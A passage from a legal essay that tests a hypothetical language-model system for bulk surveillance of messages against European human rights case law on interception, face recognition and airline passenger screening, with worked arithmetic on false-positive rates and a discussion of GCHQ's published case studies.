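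Several international bodies have taken positions closer to *Zakharov* and *Podchasov* than to *Big Brother Watch*. In a 2015 resolution on mass surveillance, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly urged states to allow the collection and analysis of personal data only with consent or under a court order based on reasonable suspicion. In 2013 Frank La Rue, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called for surveillance to be "strictly and demonstrably necessary", and the judges in *Szabó and Vissy* cited him when they adopted their own version of that standard. A 2022 report from the UN human rights office, which the judges in *Podchasov* quoted, found that most restrictions on encryption were disproportionate because they affect the general population as well as the people under investigation. None of these texts binds states, but the Strasbourg Court gives them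 some weight.

### The EU Court of Justice

The EU Court of Justice started from a stricter position and has since relaxed it. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep everybody's communications data for between six months and two years. The judges held that any limit on the protection of personal data must apply "only in so far as is strictly ..." (paragraph 52). The law did not restrict the number of officials who could see the data to what was strictly necessary, or require a court or an independent body to review their access beforehand. The judges also said that this metadata, taken together, can reveal a person's daily habits, movements and social circle.

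A year later, in *Schrems*, a case about transfers of personal data to the United States, the same court held that generalised access by public authorities to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right. Duroy and Scheinin point out that the Strasbourg judges repeated this wording almost exactly in *Podchasov*, adding only the words about safeguards. The EU version lacks those words, so a state cannot cure the breach with better oversight. Norway, which intervened in *Big Brother Watch* before the EU court relaxed its position, urged the Strasbourg judges not to adopt the EU court's "strict necessity" method.

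In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), French campaigners and others challenged national laws that required companies to keep communications data. The EU court created an exception that allows a state to order general and indiscriminate retention, subject to procedural safeguards, when it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" (paragraph 137). Duroy and Scheinin regard this as a reversal and think the court has since moved further in the same direction. In 2022 it upheld the directive on airline passenger records by reading its provisions narrowly, and in 2024 it decided that some retention of internet addresses was not a serious interference.

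It is a smaller reversal than they suggest. A state relying on the 2020 exception must show an existing or foreseeable threat, whereas under *Big Brother Watch* it can run a permanent system to look for dangers nobody has yet identified. The exception also concerned records about communications, and it left in place what the court had said in *Schrems* about generalised access to the content of communications.

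### Has Strasbourg replaced proportionality with procedure?

Duroy and Scheinin disagree with both where the Strasbourg Court drew the line in 2021 and how it decided. The Court's eight criteria cover whether the law is clear, who authorises the interception, how long the agency keeps the material and who supervises the system. A system that meets them counts as justified, even though the Court has not assessed what the interception achieves. Duroy and Scheinin found that the word "proportionality" appears 60 times in *Big Brother Watch* and 18 times in *Centrum för rättvisa*, but in the Court's own assessment it always describes what national authorities should do. The judges called the British and Swedish systems "valuable" and of "vital importance" without public evidence of how well they worked.

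In their view, a proper test would establish both the harm a system does to privacy and the benefit the state has shown or has good grounds to expect, then compare the two. The state would carry the burden of proof. They think the Court's deference leaves that burden on the individual, who has to explain why they deserve privacy without seeing the evidence.

Duroy and Scheinin's explanation is partly political. Western European governments have complained for years that the Court interferes too much, especially over terrorism and migration, and have used joint declarations to press it to leave more to national authorities. Duroy and Scheinin think the Court yielded to this pressure on surveillance, but more for some states than others. In cases against Russia and Hungary, the judges expected the government to prove with examples that its supervision worked in practice. In a 2022 case against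 Bulgaria, they insisted that safeguards must work in practice as well as on paper. But they approved the British and Swedish systems in principle while admitting that they had only "limited information" about how such systems operate. Britain and Sweden have also historically lost a low proportion of their cases in Strasbourg.

The charge of double standards is partly right, but it is weakened by the fact that Britain lost. The judges faulted Britain for letting a minister authorise interception without an independent check, a criticism very close to the one they had made of Hungary's justice minister five years earlier. They also had specific reasons to distrust Russia. Paragraph 303 of *Zakharov* cites evidence that the defects in Russian law were producing arbitrary and abusive surveillance.

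The focus on procedure predates 2021. In *Szabó and Vissy* the Court said it was examining the legislation and its safeguards "rather than the proportionality of any specific measures" (paragraph 58), and it took the same approach in *Zakharov*. In both cases, an independent person had to be able to check whether there were grounds to suspect the individual and whether the surveillance was necessary (strictly necessary, in *Szabó and Vissy*). What had to be checked changed in the 2021 cases, where the procedure could start without a particular individual as its target.

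The wording on states' margin of appreciation changed too. Paragraph 232 of *Zakharov* and paragraph 57 of *Szabó and Vissy* refer only to "a certain margin". The word "wide" appears in paragraph 338 of *Big Brother Watch*, where the judges took it from an older German case. Duroy and Scheinin write that *Zakharov* kept a wide margin, so the break in 2021 is sharper than the critics describe, which helps their argument.

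The Court's approach has two serious defences. The first is subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights, under Strasbourg's supervision. Scholars who favour procedural review think it encourages national parliaments and courts to do the weighing properly, instead of waiting for an international court to redo it. The second is secrecy. States have a legitimate need to hide how their interception works, as the European Court of Human Rights accepted in paragraph 322, so little reliable information reaches the public or the judges. A judge who has not seen the intelligence can't sensibly say how many plots a programme stopped, but she can say whether someone independent has seen that material and had the power to stop the programme.

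In his separate opinion in *Zakharov*, Judge Dedov, the Russian member of the European Court of Human Rights, argued that the Court should decide individual cases instead of approving surveillance by reading the law. In two leading judgments, the Court had approved the German and British surveillance laws because the rules looked sound. Scandals followed in both countries. A security service had intercepted the German chancellor's phone calls, and the British had given an American agency access to a huge store of communications. Dedov thought this showed that the Court's approach had been a mistake from the start. But most people never learn that an agency has read their messages, so they cannot bring an individual case, which is why the Court lets them challenge the law itself.

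The secrecy defence justifies less than its supporters claim. Secrecy is a good reason for judges in Strasbourg not to weigh classified evidence themselves, but they should still ask whether anybody has weighed it. The Court could have required Britain and Sweden to show that an independent body with full access had tested what bulk interception achieved and compared that with the harm to privacy. In *Zakharov* it told Russia that the government had to illustrate "the practical effectiveness of the supervision arrangements" with examples (paragraph 284). It could have made the same demand about the benefits of interception without seeing any classified evidence. Duroy and Scheinin are more persuasive on this point, although "near-absolute deference" is too strong a description of judgments that both governments lost.

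Later cases have not settled which approach will prevail. In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (February 2026), the European Court of Human Rights condemned rules that let the Hungarian state run secret "integrity tests" on some groups of its employees. The state could order the tests indiscriminately, and the law did not limit the surveillance to what was strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions. The Court therefore still uses the language of *Szabó and Vissy*, though both cases were against Hungary.

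The Court repeated its finding about essence in *Vorobyev and Others*, which concerned the same Russian law as *Podchasov*. According to IRIS Merlin, a European media law service, the Court found another violation over stored communications data in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, two days after *Podchasov*. It also ruled against Russia on face recognition in *Glukhin* (2023), but avoided saying whether the technology could be justified in general. Duroy and Scheinin want the essence of privacy applied in a prominent case against a Western European state, and fear that *Podchasov* will otherwise remain an isolated ruling.

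Grand Chamber judgments also carry more weight than those of ordinary seven-judge Chambers. The Grand Chamber decided *Zakharov*, *Big Brother Watch* and *Centrum för rättvisa*, while Chambers decided *Szabó and Vissy* and *Podchasov*. A government that runs bulk interception of foreign communications can therefore reasonably rely for now on *Big Brother Watch* and *Centrum för rättvisa*, both from 2021.

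### A model that reads everyone and reports a few

None of these judgments is about a language model, and the invented system doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It reads the content of 20 million people's messages without a suspect in mind, and it puts about 20,180 of those people in front of an analyst. Under each standard, the agency would have to show something different:

| Standard | What the agency would have to show | Likely result |
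|---|---|---|
| *Zakharov* | Facts that point to a particular person, before it intercepts anything | It fails, because it has no such facts about anyone |
| *Szabó and Vissy* | A strict need for vital intelligence in an individual operation | It fails unless it can tie the search to a real operation |
| *Big Brother Watch* | Independent authorisation and safeguards at every stage | It might pass, if the reasoning extends to domestic messages |
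| *Podchasov* | Sufficient safeguards on its access to content, if any safeguards are sufficient | Uncertain |
| EU Court of Justice | That it has no generalised access to content | It fails, where EU law applies |

The agency might want to call the system targeted because the software brings only one person in a thousand to an analyst's attention. Intelligence services have defended older systems in much the same way, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Bulk Surveillance*. If a court accepted this argument, the interference would look small and precise.

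Calling the system targeted would also bring in the strictest rules. Targeted surveillance requires reasonable suspicion first, but here the surveillance produces the suspicion. The model must read a message to flag it, so the agency has already intercepted and searched that message without grounds, even if the flag then supplies the suspicion an analyst needs to open it. In *Zakharov*, the Court objected to orders covering every call in the area where a crime had taken place, even though those orders started from a known crime. The agency could avoid the suspicion requirement only by arguing that the steps before an analyst opens the message are not interferences, which the Grand Chamber rejected in 2021.

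"Bulk" is the more accurate description, because the law distinguishes the two kinds of surveillance by what the agency knew before it collected anything, regardless of how many people it ends up reporting. Duroy and Scheinin define mass surveillance by its purpose of finding unknown targets, which is this system's only purpose. In *Big Brother Watch*, the judges treated the whole operation as bulk interception even when an agency searched intercepted traffic for a suspect's email address and ended up with only a few people's messages (paragraph 346).

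The agency would then benefit from the wide margin, but it would have to fit a language model into rules written for search terms. A warrant application must include the categories of selectors, and a model has no list of selectors. The agency could describe its instruction to the model ("find messages that suggest someone is planning an attack") as a kind of selector, but the person signing the warrant would learn very little from that about which messages the model would flag. An email address identifies one account and a keyword matches a word, but the messages selected by the instruction depend on how the model interprets it.

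The bulk label also makes the case more like *Podchasov*. In paragraph 77 the judges warned that weakened encryption would make it technically possible to carry out "routine, general and indiscriminate surveillance of personal electronic communications". The invented agency would be doing this as a matter of policy. Its best answer is that a machine's reading is not "access" by the authorities, who see only the model's output. But if the agency keeps the store and can put new questions to it at any time, it has access in the ordinary sense, even if it hasn't yet asked about most people.

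A third possibility is to apply the bulk rules when the model scans everyone's messages and the individual rules before an analyst opens anybody's file. An independent person would have to check that there were grounds to suspect each flagged person and that reading their messages was likely to produce vital intelligence. This fits the Court's view that the interference grows as the process goes on, and it gives the second condition in *Szabó and Vissy* a practical effect.

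The Grand Chamber did not go that far. It called for prior internal approval of selectors tied to an individual, a lighter check that an agency's own staff can carry out. A government would also object to the workload. With 20,180 flagged people and ten minutes for each, a single judge would need about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to review one run of the model. But an agency that finds so many individual checks impractical is proposing to open the messages of some 20,000 innocent people without independent review of the reasons.

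## Checking the legal basis and the safeguards

Article 8 requires an interference to be "in accordance with the law", so the hypothetical agency must point to a law that permits its search before a court weighs the agency's reasons.

### What counts as law

The measure must have some basis in domestic law. In the UK, this can be an Act of Parliament, a common-law power, or an official policy that is enforceable and sits within a legal framework. The rule must also be accessible, meaning that people can find and understand it. It must be foreseeable too, so that a person can see roughly how it might affect them and officials cannot decide for themselves how far it goes.

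Most disputes are about that limit on officials. In a 2019 UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Sumption said that the scope of a power must not depend in practice on "the will of those who apply it". *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on face recognition in London, illustrates the point with two stop-and-search powers. Under a British anti-terrorism law, officers could search people on a hunch alone, and the Strasbourg Court found a breach in 2010. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a power aimed at knife crime. It was also broad, but the police needed evidence that the searches were necessary, had to confine them to a defined area for a limited time, and had to tell each person why they were being searched.

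The foreseeability test has to be modified for secret surveillance, since a law that let suspects predict when the police would tap their phones would be useless. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the law is clear enough for the public to know in what circumstances, and on what conditions, the authorities may use the power. More intrusive powers require more precise laws.

Courts give an agency little credit for good rules that the public cannot read. In *Big Brother Watch*, the British government told the judges that it kept intercepted data about who contacted whom for several months at most. Its published code mentioned only a general limit, normally two years. The judges accepted the shorter period as reasonable but said the government should have put it in legislation or some other general measure (paragraph 423). An agency with a careful internal policy on language models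 would therefore have to publish at least the main points.

British courts assess legality separately from proportionality. In secret surveillance cases, the Strasbourg Court assesses legality and necessity together, because it accepts a law as adequate only if its safeguards limit surveillance to what is necessary (paragraph 334). The British separation helps explain how London's police won a 2026 case about face recognition without having to show that they needed the technology.

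### Face recognition in Moscow and London

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard cut-out of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey, without Glukhin's name, on a public Telegram channel. They identified him in less than two days and arrested him at an underground station a few days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object". The court counted the cut-out as such an object because it had a prop to hold it up.

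Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges accepted that they had, because the police found him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. The judges had "strong doubts" about the quality of the law. It allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could mean any court case, and it did not limit who the police might look for. The government could not point to any procedure for authorising or supervising the searches.

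Despite those doubts, the judges assumed that the police were pursuing a legitimate aim, preventing crime, and decided the case on whether the measure was necessary. They said that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification, but Glukhin had committed a minor offence and endangered no one. Using the technology to find him did not meet a "pressing social need", so Russia had breached Article 8. The ruling is a strong precedent against using such tools on peaceful protesters, but it gives much less guidance on how detailed a law on face recognition has to be.

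The London case was almost the reverse, because it concerned only the rules. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, head of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. The police adopted a new policy in September 2024, which the claimants also challenged in November. In December the police agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their complaint about the old policy.

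The revised London policy allows cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in operations to protect events or infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It sets out who may go on each watchlist. A senior officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate, and the software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had found South Wales Police's rules too vague about whom the cameras could look for and where. Holgate and Farbey decided that the London policy had neither fault and dismissed the claim in April 2026.

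The most contested part of the policy was its definition of a crime hotspot. The police divide London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres and score each one on the number, harm and frequency of its crimes. A hexagon can count as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its part of the city. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who gave evidence for the claimants, calculated that the policy let the police put cameras in 85% of London, counting hotspots and the additional area where cameras were allowed. A later calculation gave 62%. The judges found neither figure helpful, because a power can cover a large area without being arbitrary.

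The High Court was right on the question it had to answer. But its answer also shows how little the foreseeability test protects people, since a rule that allows cameras nearly everywhere is foreseeable. The police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. The case did not address whether London needs that much scanning. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), an official summary of the judgment, records that the claimants did not challenge proportionality.

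Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, regrets how narrow the challenge was. The judges accepted that officers might have used the same watchlist at two places, although the police are supposed to build a new one for each deployment. But the judges treated this as a question about how the police followed the policy, which the claimants had not raised. They also refused to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, or links to ordinary CCTV. Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the appeal, but no decision on permission appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The government has promised to put a new legal framework for face recognition before Parliament.

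The invented agency could learn something from the London policy, but unlike the police, it has no list of people to look for. Police officers decide whom to put on the list, under published rules, before a face recognition camera searches for them. The agency's policy might let the model flag "messages that suggest someone is planning an attack", and the model would then identify that person.

Leaving the choice to a model instead of officers does not remove human discretion, because people still write the instruction, choose the training examples and decide how suspicious a message must look before the model flags it. If no rule governs those decisions, the reach of the power depends on the will of whoever makes them, which is the fault that Lord Sumption described. The agency could argue that the model is still less arbitrary than officers, because it has no personal grudges and applies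 the same instruction to everybody. British judges do define arbitrariness in terms of human failings such as "whim, caprice, malice", but the people who set up the model can have those failings too.

### The eight criteria

The European Court of Human Rights has a more detailed checklist for bulk interception. Its older list for targeted surveillance had six items, and the first two were the offences that could justify a phone tap and the kinds of people whose phones the police could tap. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court replaced those two with broader ones and added independent supervision and review. National law must clearly define all eight matters in the table below (paragraph 361). The right-hand column restates each as a question about an AI system.

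| | What the law must define | The question for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reasons that can justify bulk interception | For what purposes may the agency run the model, and may it reuse the model for others? |
| 2 | When the state may intercept a person's communications | Whose messages does the model read, and whose did the agency use to train it? |
| 3 | How the agency obtains permission | Who outside the government approves the model, its instructions and later versions? |
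| 4 | How the agency selects, reads and uses the material | What makes the model flag a message, and what must an analyst check before opening it? |
| 5 | The precautions for passing material to others | Who else receives the flags, the summaries or the model itself, and can the company hosting it see the messages? |
| 6 | How long interception and storage last, and when the agency must destroy material | When does the agency delete scores, summaries and conclusions about people? |
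| 7 | How an independent body supervises the system, and what it can do about breaches | Can the supervisor read the logs, rerun the model and have it switched off? |
| 8 | How an independent body reviews the system afterwards | Can a person who suspects a wrong flag get someone to look into it and order its removal? |

The judges assess the system as a whole rather than counting how many criteria a state satisfies. They consider how it works in practice and whether anyone has abused it, and a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. For example, a state may intercept for fairly broad reasons if other rules prevent it from using those reasons as an excuse. The judges also give states a wide margin of appreciation in deciding what type of interception system they need, but a narrower one in operating it (paragraph 347). Choosing an AI model and setting its threshold would be part of operating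 the system, so the narrower margin would apply.

### What replaces a search term

The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply to a language model. When an agency uses search terms, a supervisor can read them. The British and Dutch governments told the Court that even explaining search terms in a warrant would seriously hamper interception. The judges accepted that a warrant could not list every term, but insisted that it should at least name the types or categories of terms (paragraph 354), because the search terms determine whose messages an analyst may read.

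An agency that searches with a prompt, a written instruction to the model, could include the full prompt in its application, but the prompt alone would not show what the model will flag. A prompt asking for signs of an attack might pick up angry political arguments, violent song lyrics or a draft thriller. The person approving the application would need to see test results, including examples of what the model flagged by mistake, and the score at which the agency will treat a message as suspicious.

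A learned pattern is even harder to check, because there is no text to approve. If the agency trains a model on messages from past plots, the closest equivalent to a category of search terms is a description of the training examples and how staff decided which ones counted as plots. If nearly all the examples come from one ideology or one language, the system may effectively be searching for people who share it, even though nobody chose that as a criterion. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that airline passenger screening cannot use self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review.

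Search terms tied to an identifiable person need stronger safeguards. Under paragraph 355, the agency must justify each term and record its reasons, and someone else inside the agency must check those reasons before anyone uses the term. A prompt that names a person clearly counts as such a term, and so does a follow-up request to summarise everything a flagged person has written. Analysts could also give the model samples of someone's writing and ask it to find anonymous messages in the same style. That search contains no name or email address, but it targets one individual just as much as a search for an address would.

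### New versions, logs and deletion

A model update has no close parallel in the judgment. British analysts added search terms one at a time and wrote down a reason for each. Replacing or retraining a model can immediately change which of 20 million people come under suspicion, even if the warrant stays the same. A commercial supplier might do this without telling the agency.

The safest reading of the third criterion is that permission covers a particular version of the model. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same test messages and ask for fresh approval only if the two versions flagged noticeably different messages, since sending every minor software fix to a judge would be pointless. The old British warrants lapsed after six months in national security cases, and ministers could renew them only after seeing an assessment of what the interception had achieved. Renewal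 is a natural time to re-examine the model, although six months is a long wait if the model has changed several times.

Supervisors also need records to inspect, and the judges required detailed ones at every stage (paragraph 356). For an AI system, this should mean at least the version, the prompt, the threshold, the messages flagged and what the analyst decided about each. The analyst's rejections matter as much as the acceptances because they show how often the model was wrong. An explanation written by the model is weaker evidence because it may not describe what actually produced the flag. The log should not become another store of private information. If it holds a suspicion score for each of the 20 million, the agency has created a file on every one of them.

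The British system had fairly detailed deletion rules. The agency kept messages for complex searches for a few days, and those it selected for examination usually for no more than a few months. The law also required it to destroy copies, extracts and summaries once it no longer needed them, a rule that applies well to what language models produce. If a model infers from a man's messages that he is depressed or has lost his faith, that inference should be deleted with the messages. It might be kept longer, because analysts may already have copied it into a report, and the old British rules let the agency keep reports that cited deleted material.

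### Why the British system failed

The system had an independent commissioner's office, which inspected 970 warrants in 2016, and a special tribunal that could hear complaints from people who had no proof that anyone had intercepted their messages. The European Court of Human Rights praised both, but decided that they could not compensate for three weaknesses at the beginning of the process. Later inspections can reveal that an agency searched for the wrong things, but only after it has read the messages.

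One weakness was that a minister made the final decision on a warrant. An AI equivalent would be a system that an agency puts into use once its own technical or ethics board has approved it. Such a board may know more about models than a judge, but it is not independent of the executive.

Another fault was that the warrant applications left out the categories of search terms. The certificates meant to limit what analysts could read were also vague. One covered "material providing intelligence on terrorism". A warrant to use "AI tools to identify threats to national security" would repeat the mistake, because the person signing it could not tell from it whose messages the model was likely to select or why.

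British analysts who searched for an identifiable person had to write down why the search was necessary and proportionate. The commissioner thought their explanations were good, but nobody had to check them before the search. The same fault would arise if an analyst could type a name into a chat window and get a summary of that person's life without anyone checking the request first. It would be easier to overlook there, because using a chat window feels more like asking a question than starting a search.

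### What UK law asks of agencies now

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced the law that the Court condemned. A minister still issues bulk interception warrants, but an independent judicial commissioner must approve the decision first. The warrant must set out the operational purposes for which analysts may select material. The Act has no separate rules for AI, so an agency that uses a model must follow the ordinary ones, including the duty to consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result.

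Those rules would stop the invented agency if its 20 million people lived in Britain. The main purpose of a bulk interception warrant must be to obtain communications sent or received by people outside the British Islands, or data associated with them. To find and read the messages of a particular person known to be in the country, an analyst generally needs a separate, targeted warrant. Unless Parliament changed this, a general search of domestic messages would have no basis in the interception power and would fail before anyone considered whether it was necessary.

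For a lawful foreign search, much would depend on how closely the commissioner examined the case. The commissioner reviews the minister's reasons using the principles of judicial review and does not make the decision afresh. The Council of Europe notes in its handbook that supervision breaches Article 8 if a judge merely endorses what a security service has done "without genuinely checking the facts", as the Strasbourg Court found in a 2021 case against Slovakia. A commissioner who doesn't know what the model looks for, or how it performed in testing, cannot check the facts that matter most.

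The Data Protection Act 2018 also applies to the intelligence services. It limits decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, but it allows exemptions to safeguard national security. If an analyst must look at each flag, the limit would probably not apply, which makes the quality of the analyst's check more important.

### The exemptions in AI law

National security exemptions in newer AI laws do not settle the matter. The EU's AI Act (2024) does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company (Article 2(3)). Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, if the police also used the invented agency's model to look for burglars, that use would fall under the Act.

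The national security exemption in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is less absolute. Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations. The exemption therefore leaves the state's obligations under other human rights treaties in place.

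Neither text could release a state from its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention has its own scope, and Article 8 treats national security as a reason a state may give for an interference, which would make no sense if the article did not cover security measures. Most of the leading judgments on surveillance concern security services. A state can suspend some Convention rights in a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it must do so formally and only as far as the emergency strictly requires. An exemption in a different law does not suspend those rights.

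EU fundamental rights law may also apply. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU Court of Justice held that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. EU law applies when a state orders phone or internet companies to keep or hand over data, but national law and the European Convention on Human Rights generally govern cases where a state agency intercepts messages without imposing duties on any company.

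The Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty similarly allows exceptions for national security, but requires states to keep them necessary and proportionate and to have an independent body review security agencies' use of personal data.

The AI Act exempts systems used only for national security from its rules for high-risk systems, which require technical documentation, automatic logs, checks on training data and human oversight. A court or commissioner would want much of the same material when applying the eight criteria, but nobody has to produce it unless national law or the warrant requires it. The Strasbourg judges could find that an agency's safeguards were inadequate, but probably only years after the agency had started using the model.

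## Checking that the system works: error rates and evidence of benefit

A state could meet all eight criteria with a system that never finds anyone, but the necessity test also requires the measure to work. When software searches a large population for a few people, its effectiveness depends mostly on its false positive rate, which is the share of non-targets it wrongly flags.

### Why most flags are wrong

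The base rate is the share of a population that has the feature being searched for. In the hypothetical case, it is 200 plotters in 20 million people, or 1 in 100,000. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are plotters.

People easily confuse the last two. A model that is right about 99.9% of innocent people sounds like a model whose flags are 99.9% certain, but the arithmetic gives a very different answer:

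1. The model flags 90% of the 200 plotters, so it finds 180 and misses 20.
2. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 19,999,800 people, which is about 20,000.
3. Analysts therefore receive about 20,180 names, of which 180 are right. The precision is 180 divided by 20,180, or 0.9%, which is about 1 flag in 112.
4. If an analyst needs half an hour for each flag, the review takes about 10,000 hours, or roughly six people working for a year.

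Catching more plotters barely helps. If the model found all 200, about 1 flag in 101 would be right. Making fewer mistakes about innocent people matters far more:

| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 1 in 112 | 10,090 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1 in 12 | 1,090 |
| 0.001% | 200 | Nearly 1 in 2 | 190 |

Duroy and Scheinin argue that terrorism is so rare, compared with the volume of everyday messages, that searching everyone's communications cannot be a useful way to find plotters, even with better machine learning. That goes too far, since the system in the last row of the table would be useful and is mathematically possible. Even at 0.1%, a flagged person is about 900 times more likely to be a plotter than someone picked at random, which could help an agency decide where to look next. But their argument does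 show how much the agency's case depends on a single number, which the agency has to measure.

The 0.1% error rate is also easy to misstate. If it applied to each message instead of each person, and people sent 50 messages a day, the model would wrongly flag a million messages every day. The agency can also only guess at the base rate. If there were 20 plotters instead of 200, about 1 flag in 1,100 would be correct.

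Human review reduces the harm but does not remove it. Suppose the analysts recognise every plotter and clear 99% of the innocent people. They would still send about 200 innocent people on for investigation, along with the 180 plotters.

### Airline passengers: *Ligue des droits humains*

The EU Court of Justice has ruled on a system with a high error rate. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records for everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the records with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with criteria the unit sets in advance. An official then checks each match. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

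In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the software in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches when an official checked them (paragraph 106). The court accepted that errors on this scale limited the system's suitability, but did not think they made it unsuitable, because the system had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk (paragraph 123). The court said the system's suitability depended essentially on the human check working properly (paragraph 124).

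This is a low standard, and an agency that found 180 plotters would probably meet it. Its flags would still be much less reliable than the airline matches. For one flag in six to be right, the model could flag only about 900 innocent people, so its false positive rate would have to be 22 times lower than assumed. The airline figure also combines database matches with matches against the criteria, so it does not show how well the criteria worked alone.

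The judges relied heavily on what happens after a match. The unit must review its criteria regularly to reduce false positives, a requirement the judges linked to strict necessity (paragraph 201). The criteria must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt (paragraph 200). Officials need objective rules for checking matches (paragraph 206). They may pass a name to the police only if the check leaves them with a reasonable suspicion (paragraph 204), so a flag that is right once in 112 times would not be enough by itself.

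In paragraph 194, the judges held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, "without human intervention or review". They explained in paragraph 195 that if nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, an official cannot check the match properly and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court, for example as discriminatory.

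### Does the exclusion cover language models?

Read literally, the exclusion does not cover most language models, because a model's numerical weights normally stay fixed until its developer trains a new version, and the agency can test each version before using it. It more likely covers a system that stores what it has learned from earlier searches and rewrites its own instructions, or one that the supplier updates automatically without the agency reviewing the change.

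The judges' reasons apply more widely than their rule, because a model with billions of fixed weights can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, describes the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. On that reading, the exclusion might also cover a model that learned from old case files what a suspicious message looks like, even if it never changed afterwards.

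Human review is a good check on some flags. If the model picks out a message in which two people discuss where to leave a bomb, an analyst can judge it by reading it, without knowing why the model chose it. Review is a much weaker check when the model flags someone because of many small signs spread over months of messages, since no single message would show the analyst whether the flag was right. These are also the cases where a language model would add most to an ordinary keyword search.

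The ruling interprets one word in a directive about air travel, so it does not directly govern an intelligence agency that intercepts messages itself. But courts could apply its reasoning about the right to challenge a match in court to other systems wherever EU law applies, because that right comes from the EU Charter.

### The six cases in *A Question of Trust*

A government may answer doubts about error rates by pointing to plots that its agencies have stopped. The best-known British examples come from Anderson (2015), in *A Question of Trust*, a review of surveillance law after the Snowden leaks. David Anderson was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an outside lawyer who could see secret material. In *Annex 9* he published outlines of six cases in which GCHQ had used bulk data:

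| Case | What GCHQ started with | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Late 2000s | A known terrorist whose trail had gone cold | The suspect's trail, and links to extremists in the UK |
| 2. 2010 | A senior al-Qaida leader and his network abroad | An airline worker in the UK who had offered to help with an attack |
| 3. 2010 | Intelligence about a plot and the plotters' unusual ways of communicating | Operatives in several European countries |
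| 4. 2011 | Unclear | A group of British extremists and their contact with al-Qaida |
| 5. No date given | Men who were blackmailing hundreds of children online | Their names and locations, and an accomplice |
| 6. 2014 | Known Islamic State extremists in Syria | An unknown contact, whose arrest prevented a bombing in Europe |

The starting point of the second case comes from a later official account, since the 2015 outline leaves it out.

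Duroy and Scheinin conclude that in at least four of the cases, and possibly all six, GCHQ used bulk data to follow up a suspicion it already had. They think the full facts would support the findings of SURVEILLE, an EU-funded project that rated mass surveillance as moderately useful at best. The outlines mostly support their conclusion. Five cases began with a known person, crime or plot, and the outline of the fourth is too vague to classify. According to *Case study A8/2*, a fuller official account linked to the third case, GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service, were investigating the foreign contacts of a terrorist cell that the authorities had already broken up. GCHQ looked for patterns of behaviour that suggested planning, and an email address led it to a new plot in the UK.

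But following up a suspicion can still involve intercepting people who are not suspects. In the third and sixth cases, GCHQ found people it had not identified before by searching data it had collected in bulk. These cases are some evidence for keeping bulk data and searching it with specific leads. None of the six clearly shows GCHQ finding a plotter by searching a whole population for people who seemed dangerous, which is what the invented agency wants to do. The third comes closest, but GCHQ knew which distinctive communication methods to look for, and few innocent people are likely to have used them. A model instructed to find "signs of an attack" has nothing so specific to search for.

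### The agencies' reply

The agencies can say that their most convincing successes have to stay secret. Anderson had seen evidence he could not publish, including detailed intelligence reports, and wrote in *Chapter 7* of his report that he had "not the slightest doubt" that bulk interception was valuable. He added that its value did not make it proportionate, which was for the courts to decide, and that the public should take only so much on trust.

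David Anderson looked again at the evidence for bulk powers in his *Bulk Powers Review* (2016). His team examined further cases, questioned analysts and read internal papers, including some that described failures. He found that just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports used data from bulk interception. In the days after terrorist attacks in France, GCHQ used this data to sort through about 1,600 leads. The UK government said that the review made "absolutely clear the critical importance of bulk powers".

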